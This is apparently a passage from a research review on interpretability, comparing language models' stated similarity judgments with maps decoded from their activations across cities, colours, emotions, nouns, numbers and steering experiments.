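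These results show that a high probe score isn't enough to establish that a model has a world model. They leave open whether language models have one, as Barenholtz says, and his largest model had only 7 billion parameters. He also didn't test whether models use the decoded information. The decoded geography can come from word associations and still reflect the world, because those associations can have a geometry of their own. In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) prove that the months form a circle in word embeddings because how often two months occur together depends only on the time between them. They explain the decodable coordinates of cities in a similar way. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (2026) extends the argument to other symmetries, including those of musical chords.

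Barenholtz's comparison mostly weakens the case for calling a model dishonest when its answers don't match its activations. Few people would say that a table of word vectors has beliefs about where Lagos is. If such a table gives much of the same map as the model's activations, the map alone is poor evidence that the model holds a belief its answers conceal.

The decoded maps are also too imprecise to settle some disagreements. Reno is less than 3° west of San Diego, but the median error of Barenholtz's Llama-2 probe was about 8° of longitude. If a model answered that Reno was northeast of San Diego and the probe placed it to the northwest, the probe's result would be close to chance.

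### Maps that fade in later layers

Singh and Chopra (2026), in *Geometry of Human Perceptual Domains Emerges Transiently in LLM Representations*, gave four models short prompts such as "The description of the color given as #9B081A", with similar prompts for musical notes, tastes and emotions. At every layer, they recorded the last token's activation, computed the cosine distances between items and drew a two-dimensional map with MDS, without training any probes. They then used RSA and Procrustes alignment to compare the distances and maps with those from human similarity judgments.

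The maps were weak in the early layers. The match with people's judgments generally peaked first for taste, then pitch, then colour, and weakened afterwards. At its peak, the colour map was a clear circle, and pitch formed a smooth arc. The emotion map also became organised in the middle layers but stayed fairly stable to the end. The pattern varied somewhat between models. In Qwen-3-4B, for example, the colour map partly recovered in the deeper layers before fading again. The taste results were noisy and matched human judgments less well pair by pair, so their early peak is the least certain.

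*Probing the Geometry of Color Representations in Multilingual Language Models* (Loyola, Marrese-Taylor and Hoyos-Idrobo, 2026) found that colour also fades in later layers. It compared activations for colour descriptions with CIELAB, a colour space designed so that distances match perceived differences. For everyday English descriptions and more fanciful names, the match peaked between layers 0 and 6 and fell by about 80% by the last layer. The peaks were only 0.20 to 0.26 out of 1, in samples of 122 descriptions. Descriptions containing a basic colour word, such as "bright red", matched three to four times as well at their peak as those without one, such as "dull teal".

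The similarity between colour maps from different languages also fell between layer 0 and the last layer, from 0.71 to 0.56 in Llama-3.1-8B and from 0.62 to 0.29 in Qwen2.5-7B. A researcher who asked about colours in Korean but took the activations from English prompts could therefore find a gap between the model's answers and its activations that came partly from the change of language.

Trained probes did better on the same models. A probe at layer 6 of Mistral-7B distinguished warm colours from cool ones 96.7% of the time, although the match with CIELAB was weak throughout. But the probes also did worse in later layers, so the fading occurs partly because some of the colour information becomes harder to extract, not only because other information obscures it.

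The two studies found colour structure to be strongest at different layers. In several of Loyola and colleagues' models, including Llama-3.1-8B, it peaked at layer 0 for the small samples, before any processing, while Singh and Chopra found little structure that early. The difference probably comes from the inputs. The starting vector for "green" already carries the word's associations, and Loyola and colleagues averaged over all the tokens in a description. A hex code spreads the colour over several tokens, which the model has to combine before the last one can represent it.

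Choi and Weber (2026), in *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models*, also found maps of emotions that lasted into the late layers. They asked models to classify the emotion in Reddit comments and measured the distance between two emotions by how accurately a simple classifier could separate their activations. Classical multidimensional scaling turned these distances into a V-shaped map, with neutral at the point and pleasant and unpleasant emotions along the two arms. The map resembles the pattern in people's ratings of how pleasant and how intense emotions are. The match with those ratings was statistically significant in 36 of Gemma-2-9B's 42 layers and 17 of Mistral-7B's 32, including the last 14.

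However, Choi and Weber built the maps only from comments that the models had classified correctly, about 19% for Gemma and 14% for Mistral. As with the globe, this removed the cases where answers and activations were most likely to disagree. Word associations may also account for much of the structure, since Barenholtz could often identify the emotion in a story from averaged static vectors, even though the stories never named the emotion.

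### How the choice of layer affects the gap

When a model's answers give a good colour circle, as GPT-4's did, they may agree well with a map decoded from a middle layer. The circle may have largely gone by the last layer, so a comparison with that layer would make the model seem to describe colours better than it represents them. When a model's answers are poor, a comparison with a middle layer can suggest that the model knows more than it says, while a comparison with the last layer may show no gap.

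The model may still have the information that fades in later layers. The last layer's activation at a token serves mainly to predict the next token. After "The description of the color given as #9B081A", the next word may well be "is", whatever the colour, so the activations for different colours may become more alike. Later tokens can still get the colour from the middle layers, because attention at each layer reads that layer's input at earlier positions. Information about emotions may last through more layers because emotions affect the next word more, especially when the prompt asks the model to name them.

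Trying every layer and reporting the best one still biases the result. Choosing the layer that best matches the real world favours the truth, as a trained probe does, and choosing the one that best matches the model's answers makes the gap as small as possible. With 32 layers to choose from, the best match will also be partly luck. Barenholtz avoided this luck by choosing each model's layer on one set of places and measuring its score on another. A study of the gap can do the same, or report the result for every layer to show whether the gap depends on the choice.

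## Comparing both maps within one model

Researchers need both maps from the same model, for the same items, to find out whether its answers match its internal representations. Few have made both. The largest comparison so far is *From Associations to Activations*, in which Louis Schiekiera and colleagues ran over 17.5 million trials using 5,000 common English nouns on eight post-trained open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters.

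### From picks to a map of nouns

The models did two tasks from psychology. In forced choice, a model was given a cue noun and 16 other nouns, and had to pick the two most closely related to the cue. The sample trial in the prompt had the cue "dog", candidates such as "banana", "violin", "cat" and "leash", and the answer "cat, leash". For each cue, a program shuffled the other 4,999 nouns and split them into 313 groups, so each noun was a candidate once and the model made up to 626 picks. In free association, the model was given only the cue and had to write the first five associated words. Repeating this 126 times per cue gave up to 630 words.

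The responses go into a table with a row for each cue and a column for each response word. Some words are popular with almost any cue, so Schiekiera and colleagues reweighted the counts. If $P(j)$ is word $j$'s share of all responses and $P(j\mid i)$ is its share of the responses to cue $i$, the new entry is

$$w_{ij}=\max\left(0,\ \log\frac{P(j\mid i)}{P(j)}\right)$$

In forced choice, a noun that the model picks for every cue gets a weight of 0. A noun that it picks for about an eighth of the cues, which is the average, gets a weight of about 2.1 wherever it appears. The similarity of two cues is the cosine between their rows, so "dog" and "cat" count as similar if the model picks much the same words for both. Picking "cat" for the cue "dog" would be only one of about 600 picks that affect their similarity.

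To build the internal map, the researchers recorded each noun's activation at every layer in four kinds of text: a set of 50 sentences from the web, whose activations they averaged, the question "What is the meaning of the word …?", and the instructions for each of the two tasks. They subtracted the average activation over all nouns from each noun's activation, computed the cosine similarity between nouns, and used RSA to correlate these similarities with those from the answers. The table gives the correlations averaged over models, layers and kinds of text.

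| Compared with a model's own activations | Mean correlation |
|---|---|
| Average activations of the other seven models | 0.74 |
| The model's forced choices | 0.43 |
| FastText, a static word embedding | 0.20 |
| The model's free associations | 0.18 |
| BERT, an older language model | 0.11 |

Free association alone would have shown a wide gap between the models' answers and their internal activations. The gap is much smaller with forced choice, although the activations are the same. Most of this difference probably arises because the free-association table is so sparse. A model typically gave only about 22 different words per cue, out of many thousands that it used overall, so most pairs of nouns shared hardly any responses and had a similarity near zero. In forced choice, two unrelated nouns would share about 75 picks by chance, which leaves room for finer differences. Compressing the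 free-association table by merging columns that behave alike improved its match with the activations.

Schiekiera and colleagues suggest that forced choice could also reveal the internal geometry of closed models, whose activations outsiders can't read. With a correlation of 0.43, forced choice accounts for about 18% of the variation in internal similarity, so the resulting map would be rough, and much rougher for some models than others. The average correlation was 0.55 for Gemma-2-9B when the activations came from the forced-choice instructions, but 0.08 for Qwen2.5-7B when they came from web sentences.

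### Why other models' activations match better

The similarity between a model's internals and those of other models (0.74) is not directly comparable to the similarity between its internals and its own answers (0.43). The first comparison uses an average of about 250 tables, one for each layer of seven models, and averaging removes noise. The second uses a forced-choice table from a single pass through the candidates, so the gap may partly reflect noise.

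Two sets of activations may also agree because they share a method, since both come from the same noun in the same text and both use the cosine. A noun's frequency, or the way a tokenizer splits it, could shift activations similarly in every model without affecting which words a model picks as related. Psychologists face the same problem with questionnaires, where two scales can correlate partly because each person ticks boxes in the same style on both.

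The different kinds of text give a partial check on this.

| Text around the noun | Other models | Forced choice | FastText |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web sentences | 0.57 | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Question about meaning | 0.79–0.80 | 0.43 | 0.21 |
| Task instructions | 0.79–0.80 | 0.46 | 0.21 |

Switching to web sentences lowered all three columns by roughly a quarter, including the one for FastText, which takes no prompt. If a fixed prompt had inflated only the agreement among models, the first column should have fallen much more than the others. Web sentences seem to make a model's activations reflect word meaning less well in general. BERT's 0.11 also shows that two sets of activations needn't agree just because they are activations. However, the models were always given the same text as each other, so neither result rules out a shared method as a cause of the agreement. A better test would compare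 one model's activations from web sentences with the other models' activations from the question about meaning.

Some similarity scores are high even for unrelated networks. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) show that several popular scores rise with the number of values in an activation, and that reporting the best of many layers inflates them further. They correct for both problems by shuffling the items many times and repeating the whole analysis each time, including the choice of layer. Neither problem can explain the 0.74, because shuffling the nouns gives an average RSA correlation of zero and Schiekiera and colleagues averaged over layers. But shuffling doesn't rule out the effect of a shared method, because it separates each noun from its frequency as well as from its meaning.

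Gröger and colleagues applied their correction to vision and language models, using 1,024 images with matching text. The networks still agreed on which items were close neighbours, but there was little sign that they agreed more on overall distances as the language models improved. A comparison of answers with activations should therefore cover neighbours as well as overall distances. For the nouns, about a fifth of a word's five nearest neighbours in the activations were also among its five nearest in forced choice. About half were also among its five nearest in the other models' activations, and one in a thousand would be expected by chance.

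A small calculation shows how little the two correlations settle. Suppose that the similarities in one model's activations have a variance of 1. A part $M$ of this variance reflects meaning, a part $C$ reflects other things that all models' activations share, and the rest is peculiar to the model. Suppose also that the average over other models contains the first two parts without noise, and that the answers reflect only meaning, with reliability $\rho$, the share of their variation that is not random error. If the parts are independent, then

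$$r_{\text{other models}}=\sqrt{M+C},\qquad r_{\text{answers}}=\sqrt{M\rho}$$

Correlations of 0.74 and 0.43 give $M+C=0.55$ and $M\rho=0.18$. If the answers are perfectly reliable, $M$ is 0.18 and about two-thirds of what the models share is unrelated to meaning. If the models share only meaning, $M$ is 0.55 and the reliability of the answers is 0.34. The published correlations are consistent with both cases and with any value of $M$ between them.

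Schiekiera and colleagues also used regression to predict the internal similarities of nouns left out of the fitting. With FastText, BERT and the other models as predictors, $R^2$ was 0.569, and adding the model's own answers raised it to 0.587. Nearly all of the gain came from forced choice, which added about 0.02 on average. In the calculation above, the answers would add nothing, because the average over other models already contains everything the answers reflect. A small gain is therefore poor evidence that the answers carry little information. The gain was also uneven, and for Gemma-2-9B in web sentences it was 0.159.

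### One model's answers, another's internals

Schiekiera and colleagues take the gain as evidence that forced choice reflects something specific to each model. They also trained a classifier to identify which of the eight models had produced a noun's forced-choice similarities. It was right 99.96% of the time, compared with 58.7% for free association and 12.5% by chance. The models' answers clearly differ, but the differences might come from habits such as favouring candidates near the start of the list, or from gaps in the data. About 13% of Mistral-7B's forced-choice trials, for example, were unusable.

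The missing control is to compare one model's answers with another model's internals. If Llama's forced choices matched Mistral's activations as well as they matched Llama's own, the 0.43 would measure what language models have in common and provide little evidence about whether a model's answers reveal its own internals.

Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, ran this control on 21 open models, using output probabilities instead of activations. They gave the models pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one not. For each pair, they measured how much more probability each model assigned to the first sentence than to the second, and how strongly its answers favored the first when it was asked directly. They then correlated every model's answers with every model's probabilities. Some of the models differed from each other only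 in their random initial weights.

A model's answers matched its own probabilities no better than they matched those of a nearly identical model. The correlations never exceeded 0.25, partly because the analysis left out pairs on which nearly all the models gave the same answer. A second experiment, in which models chose the better of two words to continue a text, gave the same result. The models answered the questions well, so they understood them. Song and colleagues conclude that the answers reflect real knowledge of language, but that a model has no special access to the knowledge behind its own probabilities.

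This helps explain some gaps. A model that answers from general knowledge, as it might when describing another model, will tend to be right where its internals are typical and wrong where they are unusual, so it needn't be hiding anything when it gets them wrong. Nobody seems to have run the control for similarity maps, although the data released by Schiekiera and colleagues would make it fairly easy.

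### Numbers that are also strings

A strange answer can also match the model's internals closely. Marjieh, Veselovsky and colleagues (2025), in *What is a Number, That a Large Language Model May Know It?*, had six models rate the similarity of every pair of whole numbers from 0 to 999 on a scale from 0 to 1. They compared the ratings with two distances. The first is numerical, on a logarithmic scale, because people find 10 and 20 much easier to tell apart than 910 and 920:

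$$d(x,y)=1-e^{-|\log x-\log y|}=1-\frac{\min(x,y)}{\max(x,y)}$$

The other distance is the number of single-digit changes needed to turn one number into the other, so 100 and 200 are one change apart. Together, the two distances explained 73% of the variation in the ratings on average. The models treated numbers partly as quantities and partly as strings of digits.

Marjieh and colleagues then wrote the numbers as int(100) or str(100), the notation programmers use to mark a value as a whole number or as text.

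| Prompt | Both distances | Numerical only | Digit-string only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 73% | 61% | 21% |
| Marked as numbers | 72% | 65% | 16% |
| Marked as strings | 62% | 41% | 31% |

The labels moved the ratings in the expected direction, but some of each distance remained. *The Other Mind* (2025) also found that logarithmic distance best predicted number ratings in most of the 12 models it tested.

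Marjieh and colleagues recorded Llama-3.1-8B's activation at the end of the rating prompt and trained two probes on it, one for each distance. The table shows how the probes' predictions correlated with the true distances.

| | True numerical distance | True digit-string distance |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical probe | 0.92 | 0.39 |
| Digit-string probe | 0.53 | 0.65 |

The two true distances correlate at 0.27, so some overlap is inevitable. If each probe had picked up only its own distance plus unrelated noise, the 0.39 would have been about 0.24 and the 0.53 about 0.17. Both distances are therefore present inside the model, and the probes could not fully separate them. The probes suggest that Llama's odd rating of 100 and 200 as very similar reflects this mixture inside the model, rather than a failure to report a more accurate internal representation.

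However, the probes read layer 25 of 32 at the last token before the rating. By then the model has probably worked out much of its answer, so some agreement between the activation and the answer is almost guaranteed. Distances between the activations for the numbers themselves are better evidence. *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* (2026) used no trained probe and found that logarithmic size explained 55–63% of the variation in these distances, while the number of digits explained 8–15%. In *Embedding Models Measure in Peculiar Ways*, Opitz and Michail (2026) found that spelling had a stronger effect in models that turn a whole text into one vector. Both of the models they examined most closely placed "2.5 meters" nearer to "7.5 meters" than to "3 meters". These models weren't asked a question, so question wording can't be the cause.

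The mixture can lead to bad decisions. Marjieh and colleagues told models that they needed a compound at about 785 parts per million and could choose between test tubes at 685 and 791. The 791 tube is closer, but 685 differs from 785 by only one digit. Llama-3.1-8B chose the wrong tube in 37% of such cases, and in 47% with five-digit numbers. The error rates were 11% and 19% for Llama-3.1-70B, and 0.02% and 0.4% for GPT-4o.

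However, the similarity ratings are a poor guide to which models make these mistakes. Digit-string distance alone explained about 36% of the variation in GPT-4o's ratings but only 11% in those of Llama-3.1-70B, which made far more errors. GPT-4o's string-like ratings probably came from the wording of the question, since "similar" doesn't specify in what respect, and 100 and 200 look alike. When the researchers replaced "similar" with "close", GPT-4o's ratings became more numerical. The smaller Llama's errors are harder to explain this way, because the test-tube question has only one sensible meaning.

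### Directions fitted to the answers

Some of the agreement between a model's answers and its internal representations comes from the method of analysis. In *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) asked three models to rate 27 emotion words for pleasantness and intensity. For each emotion, they averaged a model's activations over texts that people had labelled with it and subtracted the average for neutral texts. They then found the main directions along which the 27 resulting vectors varied, and used ridge regression to predict the model's own ratings from those directions.

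In Llama-3.1-8B, positions along the fitted directions correlated with the ratings at 0.97 for pleasantness and 0.87 for intensity. These correlations can't show that the model's answers agree with its internals, because the directions were fitted to those ratings. An ordinary regression combining, say, ten directions would typically reach a correlation of about 0.6 even if the 27 words had random ratings. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that the regression aligns the directions with the ratings "by construction".

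They also report a less circular figure. The single direction along which the emotions varied most, found without using any ratings, correlated with the pleasantness ratings at 0.89 in the best layer. That is good evidence of real agreement on pleasantness. For intensity, no single direction did better than 0.54, so the 0.87 depends much more on the fitting.

Repeating the fit with people's ratings instead of the model's own gave an equally good match for pleasantness and a better one for intensity, where the correlation rose from 0.87 to 0.95. The match for intensity also improved in both of the other models. The high correlations therefore don't show that a model's ratings contain information about it that people's ratings lack. The better match for intensity may be partly because the human ratings are less noisy.

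A fair test needs words that were not used to fit the directions. Sun and colleagues applied the directions to 44,728 English words and found correlations with people's ratings of 0.71 for pleasantness and 0.23 for intensity, but they did not ask the models to rate these words. Choi and Weber avoided the circularity by building their map of emotions before comparing it with any ratings, and plain cosine distances also supported the map, but they too compared it with people's ratings.

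### What a fair comparison needs

Both maps should cover the same items and, ideally, come from the same kind of judgment. Linhardt, Neuhäuser and colleagues (2025) did this in *Cat, Rat, Meow* with 2,539 sets of three words. They asked models which of two words was closer in meaning to a third, then checked which word's activation was closer to the third word's. They scored both choices against the majority choice of human raters.

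| Model | Activations, best layer | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-0.5B | 80% | 44% |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 79% | 70% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 79% | 79% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 80% | 48% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 82% | 82% |

Small models' activations did nearly as well as large models' activations, but the small models' answers were close to guessing. Few answers were invalid, so formatting explains little of the gap. Small models apparently have trouble using the information when asked, which is a failure of elicitation.

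But answers and activations can score equally and still disagree. If both are right 82% of the time, they could agree on every set or on as few as 64% of them. If their mistakes were independent, they would agree on about 70%. Linhardt and colleagues could have counted the agreements, but they report only how well each source matched people.

The answers and activations should also come from the same context, because a change of prompt can produce a gap by itself. *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* (2026) reports that a probe on Mistral-7B predicted the logarithm of a number almost perfectly ($R^2$ above 0.998) in a dataset with fixed prompt formats, but much less well (0.51) for numbers in scientific papers. Schiekiera and colleagues handled this well by reading the cue's activation inside the forced-choice instructions. They left out the list of candidates, but this doesn't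 change the cue's activation because the list comes after the cue and attention only covers earlier tokens.

Each map also needs repeated measurement, because noise in either one lowers the correlation between them. If $r_{\text{true}}$ is the correlation that perfect measurements would give, and $\rho_a$ and $\rho_b$ are the reliabilities of the two measurements, then

$$r_{\text{observed}}=r_{\text{true}}\sqrt{\rho_a\,\rho_b}$$

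Schiekiera and colleagues report no reliabilities. Suppose they were 0.80 for the forced choices and 0.90 for the activations. The observed 0.43 would then correspond to a true correlation of

$$\frac{0.43}{\sqrt{0.80\times0.90}}=\frac{0.43}{0.849}\approx0.51$$

The correlation with other models' activations would also rise, from 0.74 to about 0.78 if their average has no noise. Noise of this size would therefore explain little of the difference between the two correlations.

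Repeating the questions won't always show how reliable a similarity table is. The forced-choice models normally gave their most probable answer, so the same prompt would produce the same picks every time, including picks that depended on which 15 other words were in the group. A researcher would have to reshuffle the groups. With the existing data, a researcher can split the response words into two random halves, build a similarity table from each and correlate the two. If the halves correlate at $r$, the reliability of the full table is roughly $2r/(1+r)$, so a correlation of 0.67 would imply a reliability of 0.80. For the activations, the researcher can split the 50 web sentences in the same way.

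The number ratings give some idea of realistic values. Marjieh and colleagues collected them a second time with some randomness in the models' answers, and the two sets had correlations between 0.79 and 0.96, depending on the model. But the correction deals only with random error, so it doesn't help when a model always favours the first candidate and its answers are perfectly repeatable but wrong.

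### No such study for cities

Cities would make a better test than nouns or emotions because their true distances are known. No published study appears to have built a map from a model's answers about the distances between cities and probed the same model for their coordinates. Bhandari and colleagues mapped the answers of LLaMA-13B, while Gurnee and Tegmark probed the later Llama-2 models. Tiblias and colleagues fitted the activations for cities to the true distances rather than to a model's stated distances. *Can LLMs Learn to Map the World from Local Descriptions?* (2025) studied models trained on descriptions of places and their surroundings. Linear probes recovered the places' coordinates from the activations but explained only 20% of the variation in the distance between two places. These results are compatible because distance is not a linear function of coordinates.

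The missing study would require few resources. A researcher could ask an open model for all 4,278 distances among the 93 US cities that Bhandari and colleagues used, with each pair in both orders and several wordings, and turn the answers into a map using multidimensional scaling. A probe trained on different cities could produce the other map from the model's activations for the city names in those same questions.

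The useful comparison is between the two maps' errors, as in the test that Ernest Davis proposed, because both maps resemble the real one and would therefore correlate with each other anyway. If the model's stated distances correlated with the true ones at 0.92, as LLaMA-13B's did, and the distances on the decoded map correlated with them at 0.90, the two sets would correlate with each other at about 0.83 even if their errors were unrelated. If both maps misplace most of the cities in the same way, they probably have a common source. But probes tend to pull every city towards the average position, so the researcher should check that the answers share more errors with the model's own decoded map than with one decoded from a different model.

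## What happens to answers when activations are changed

Suppose a researcher ran the missing study of cities and found that a model's stated distances and its decoded map misplaced the same cities in the same way. The model still might not use the map to answer. It could have learned from the same travel writing both a set of coordinates and phrases about which places are near each other. The two would then share many errors, even if the model answered from the phrases alone.

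Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, have names for the two cases. They call a representation deployable in a given context if it plays a causal role in the model's response there, and inert if a researcher can decode it but the model doesn't use it. Steering can help tell them apart. The researcher changes an activation while the model runs, usually by adding a vector to it:

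$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

Here $v$ is a direction, often taken from a probe, and $\alpha$ sets the size of the change. The remaining layers then run as normal. If the model's answers depend on the longitude that a probe reads, moving Reno's activation east along the probe's direction should change the answers about Reno. A variant replaces the activation with one recorded from a different text. With either method, the researcher should also try random changes of the same size, because a large enough change in any direction will disrupt a model.

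If the answer doesn't change, the result is harder to interpret, because the model may use the same information at another layer or get it from a token whose activations the researcher didn't change.

### Weekdays on a circle

*Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues, 2026) compares a map of activations with a map of outputs, then uses steering to test the link between them. It mostly uses Llama-3.1-8B, with questions like "What day is four days after Monday?" and others about months, letters and ages.

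They recorded the activation at the last token of each question, at layer 28 of 32, and averaged it over all questions with the same answer. For weekdays this gave seven points, and they fitted a smooth curve through them. They then did the same with the output probabilities. When the answer is Friday, the model gives most of the probability to Friday and a little to Thursday and Saturday, so the outputs for neighbouring days overlap. The distance between two sets of probabilities $p$ and $q$ was

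$$d(p,q)=\frac{1}{\sqrt2}\sqrt{\sum_i\big(\sqrt{p_i}-\sqrt{q_i}\big)^2}$$

which is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. Finally, they measured how far apart the items were along each curve and correlated the two sets of distances. For comparison, they repeated the calculation with straight lines through activation space.

| Task | Along the activation curve | Straight through activation space |
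|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.99 | 0.89 |
| Months | 0.89 | 0.53 |
| Letters | 0.999 | 0.71 |
| Ages | 0.999 | 0.36 |

The choice of distance matters even on a perfect circle. If the seven days are evenly spaced, Thursday is three times as far from Monday as Tuesday is, measured along the circle. Measured straight across, it is only

$$\frac{\sin(3\pi/7)}{\sin(\pi/7)}\approx 2.25$$

times as far. If a model said that Thursday was three times as far away, a researcher who used straight lines would conclude that it exaggerated long gaps, although its answer matched the circle in its activations exactly. The error can also go the other way. Like road distances, distances along a circle fit no flat map. Classical MDS of the seven days gives two eigenvalues of −1.8, against a largest one of 8.4, so a researcher could mistake perfectly consistent answers for incoherent ones.

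On a perfect circle, the two kinds of distance would correlate at about 0.98 and rank every pair in the same order, so RSA with rank correlations would find no difference between them. The much lower correlations for months and ages suggest that Llama's curves twist through many more dimensions than a circle.

For letters and ages, the high correlations along the curves are less impressive than they look, because Wurgaft and colleagues supplied the order of the items when they fitted the curves. Any two curves that visit the same items in the same order, with fairly even steps, will have distances that correlate almost perfectly, even if the points are otherwise random. The results for weekdays and months are better evidence, because the order came from the loop that the activations formed.

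Adding up steps also reveals a structure that the direct distances between outputs barely show. Suppose the model always gives the right day a probability of 0.96 and each neighbouring day 0.02. The direct distance between the outputs is then 0.85 for days one apart, 0.99 for days two apart and 1 for days three apart.

### Steering in both directions

The interventions are stronger evidence than the correlations. To steer from Tuesday to Friday, Wurgaft and colleagues replaced the activation at layer 28 with each of 50 points along either the fitted curve or a straight line, and recorded the output each time. Along the curve, the most probable answer moved through Wednesday and Thursday. Along the straight line, probability jumped between days that aren't neighbours, and near the middle an unrelated word sometimes became more probable than any of the days. The geometry of a circle helps explain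 this, because the midpoint of a straight line from Tuesday to Friday is only about a fifth of the way from the centre to the edge, so it isn't close to any day.

They then reversed the test by picking a path along the curve of natural outputs and using an optimiser to search for activations that would produce it. The search started from a straight line but ended closer to the activation curve.

| Task | Departure from natural outputs: curve | Departure: straight line | Match to activation curve ($R^2$): search result | Match: straight line |
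|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.34 | 0.93 | 0.77 | 0.42 |
| Months | 0.36 | 1.09 | 0.75 | 0.32 |
| Letters | 2.42 | 6.95 | 0.78 | 0.23 |
| Ages | 5.21 | 13.49 | 0.47 | 0.24 |

So the model's output depends on where the activation at this layer lies along the curve. However, the comparison with straight-line steering is imperfect. Steering along the curve changed only the 64 main components of the activation and kept the rest from the original question, while straight-line steering replaced the whole activation. This difference may explain some of the stranger outputs.

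The choice of layer is a more serious limit. Wurgaft and colleagues chose a late one so that the model would have finished computing the geometry, but by then it has also mostly chosen its next word. The final softmax step turns the last activation directly into probabilities. Park, Nief and colleagues (2026), in *The Information Geometry of Softmax*, therefore argue that two final activations should count as close if they give similar outputs, which straight-line distance does not measure. Suppose one activation gives "Paris" 90%, "the" 9.9% and "Berlin" 0.1%, and another gives the same figures with the two cities swapped. The activation halfway between them gives "the" about 62% and each city about 19%. An unrelated word can therefore become the most likely at the midpoint because of how softmax works, whatever the model knows about cities or days.

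The other limit is that the outputs were next-word probabilities. The researchers did not ask Llama how far Monday is from Thursday, and its written answer to their question would just be "Friday", which shows nothing about the distances between days. Song and colleagues found that models' answers about grammar matched their own probabilities no better than they matched those of a near-identical model, so stated judgments of similarity may not follow the curve in the probabilities.

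Wurgaft and colleagues also tested a small video model that predicts the movement of a car in a valley. Distances along the two curves correlated at 0.99. Straight-line distances gave a correlation of 0.06, because the activation curve folds back on itself. But in this test they calculated the "outputs" from the activations with a fixed formula, so the agreement is weak evidence about the model's behaviour.

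### A grid the model can follow but not use

The same method worked on a map that Llama had learned entirely from its prompt. Wurgaft and colleagues assigned unrelated words to the squares of a 5-by-5 grid and gave the model a random walk of 2,048 words, each adjacent on the grid to the one before it. The model's activations came to reflect the grid, and distances along the fitted surfaces correlated at 0.99, compared with 0.90 for straight-line distances. Steering moved the predicted position up or down the grid without moving it sideways, or sideways without moving it up or down.

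Lepori and colleagues tested whether models could use such a grid for anything else. They gave similar walks to three Gemma-3 models and OLMo-2-13B. The models reliably continued the walk with a word from a neighbouring square when the walk was in their own unfinished reply. They often failed when the walk was in the user's message, which put a few formatting tokens between the walk and the answer, even though the grid was at least as clear in their activations.

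In a harder test, the prompt gave the walk and then examples of a rule, such as pairing each word with the one two squares below it. The models had to apply the rule to another word. They did best on a 4-by-4 grid, where they got about 40% right. When the prompt listed every word's coordinates instead of the walk, some models got more than 75% right, so the rule itself wasn't the main problem. Closed reasoning models did somewhat better than the open ones when given the walk, but were still unreliable.

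These results are compatible with the steering experiment. A model can continue a walk by knowing only which squares touch, without using the grid as a whole. A researcher who decoded the grid and then asked the model where two words lay relative to each other might find that the answers differed widely from the grid, because the model did not use the grid to answer that question.

### Moving a city

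Chen and colleagues had GPT-Neo complete sentences about real cities, of the form "… is located in the country of". They changed the activation of the city's name at layer 12 of 24, rather than at a late layer, in 80 steps whose direction they chose with a probe. Moving the decoded position towards the true one raised accuracy by only 0.18 percentage points, while moving it away cut accuracy by about 50 points, to nearly zero.

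Chen and colleagues suggest that the model was already close to its best, so there was little to gain from a better position. The pushes towards and away from the truth may also have differed greatly in size. With squared error, pushes towards the truth shrink as the probe's error shrinks, while pushes away from it grow as the error grows. The collapse might then reflect general damage to the model. Random changes had no effect in a related test, but this counts against the explanation only if those changes were as large.

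In a more specific test, Chen and colleagues trained a classifier to name a city's country from GPT-Neo's last layer. They then edited Tokyo's activation at an earlier layer so that the probe would place it in Buenos Aires. The classifier's scores for Argentina and Brazil rose, while those for Japan, China and South Korea fell. General damage to the activation would be unlikely to produce that pattern. But the shift was too small to change the classifier's answer, so the decoded position was probably only one of several things that identified the country.

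*Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) points out that Chen and colleagues tested only how well activations matched the real map. If a model's own map is distorted, the true coordinates are the wrong target, because moving a city towards them could make its position less consistent with those of other cities. Chen and colleagues also asked for countries, not distances. A more direct test would move one city and check whether all its stated distances change to fit the new position.

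Later experiments used described scenes. In *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models* (2025), the researchers changed an object's position in a three-dimensional space decoded from the model's activations, then asked the model which direction the object was in. The answer usually matched the edited position. *From Human Cognition to Neural Activations* (2026) also found that changing activations in the middle layers shifted spatial answers. However, its probes explained at most 37–40% of the variation in the relevant spatial quantities, and the paper describes the representations as fragmented and only weakly integrated into the models' decisions.

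### Links instead of coordinates

A model may be able to answer spatial or family questions without storing anything like a map. Qin, Cohen and Reddy (2026) tested this in *Cognitive Maps in Large Language Models*, using 11 open models and 14 kinds of relation, including family trees and comparisons of age. A typical prompt was "Alice has daughter Beth; Beth has daughter Carol", followed by a question about an unstated relation, such as who Alice's granddaughter is. Models with more than about 10 billion parameters generally answered well, even when random three-letter strings replaced the names.

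Qin and colleagues then built what they call mosaics, by combining activations from two prompts. In one experiment, the other prompt said that Daisy has daughter Eve and Eve has daughter Fiona. They put Eve's activations in place of Beth's at the first mention of Beth. If Eve's activations had carried the fact that Daisy is her mother, the model should have named Daisy. It named Alice, and it treated Carol as Eve's daughter. So the activation held a name and a place in the family structure as separate parts, roughly

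$$a(\text{name},\text{role})\approx \phi(\text{name})+\psi(\text{role})$$

Researchers took a model's activations for the same name in two prompts, where the name had different roles, and subtracted one set from the other. When they applied the difference to new names, the models answered as if two people had swapped places.

Another mosaic tested whether the model represents a person's role as a position in the family. In the main prompt, Alice's daughter is Beth and Beth's daughter is Carol, so Carol is Alice's granddaughter. In the second prompt, Alice's mother is Beth and Beth's daughter is Carol, so Carol is Alice's sister. Qin and colleagues replaced the activations for the second statement in the main prompt, including Carol's name, with those from the second prompt. If the model had worked out Carol's position in the family as it read, her activation would have encoded her position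 as a sister. If it had stored only the link from Beth to Carol, it would have combined that link with the first one in the main prompt and called Carol a granddaughter.

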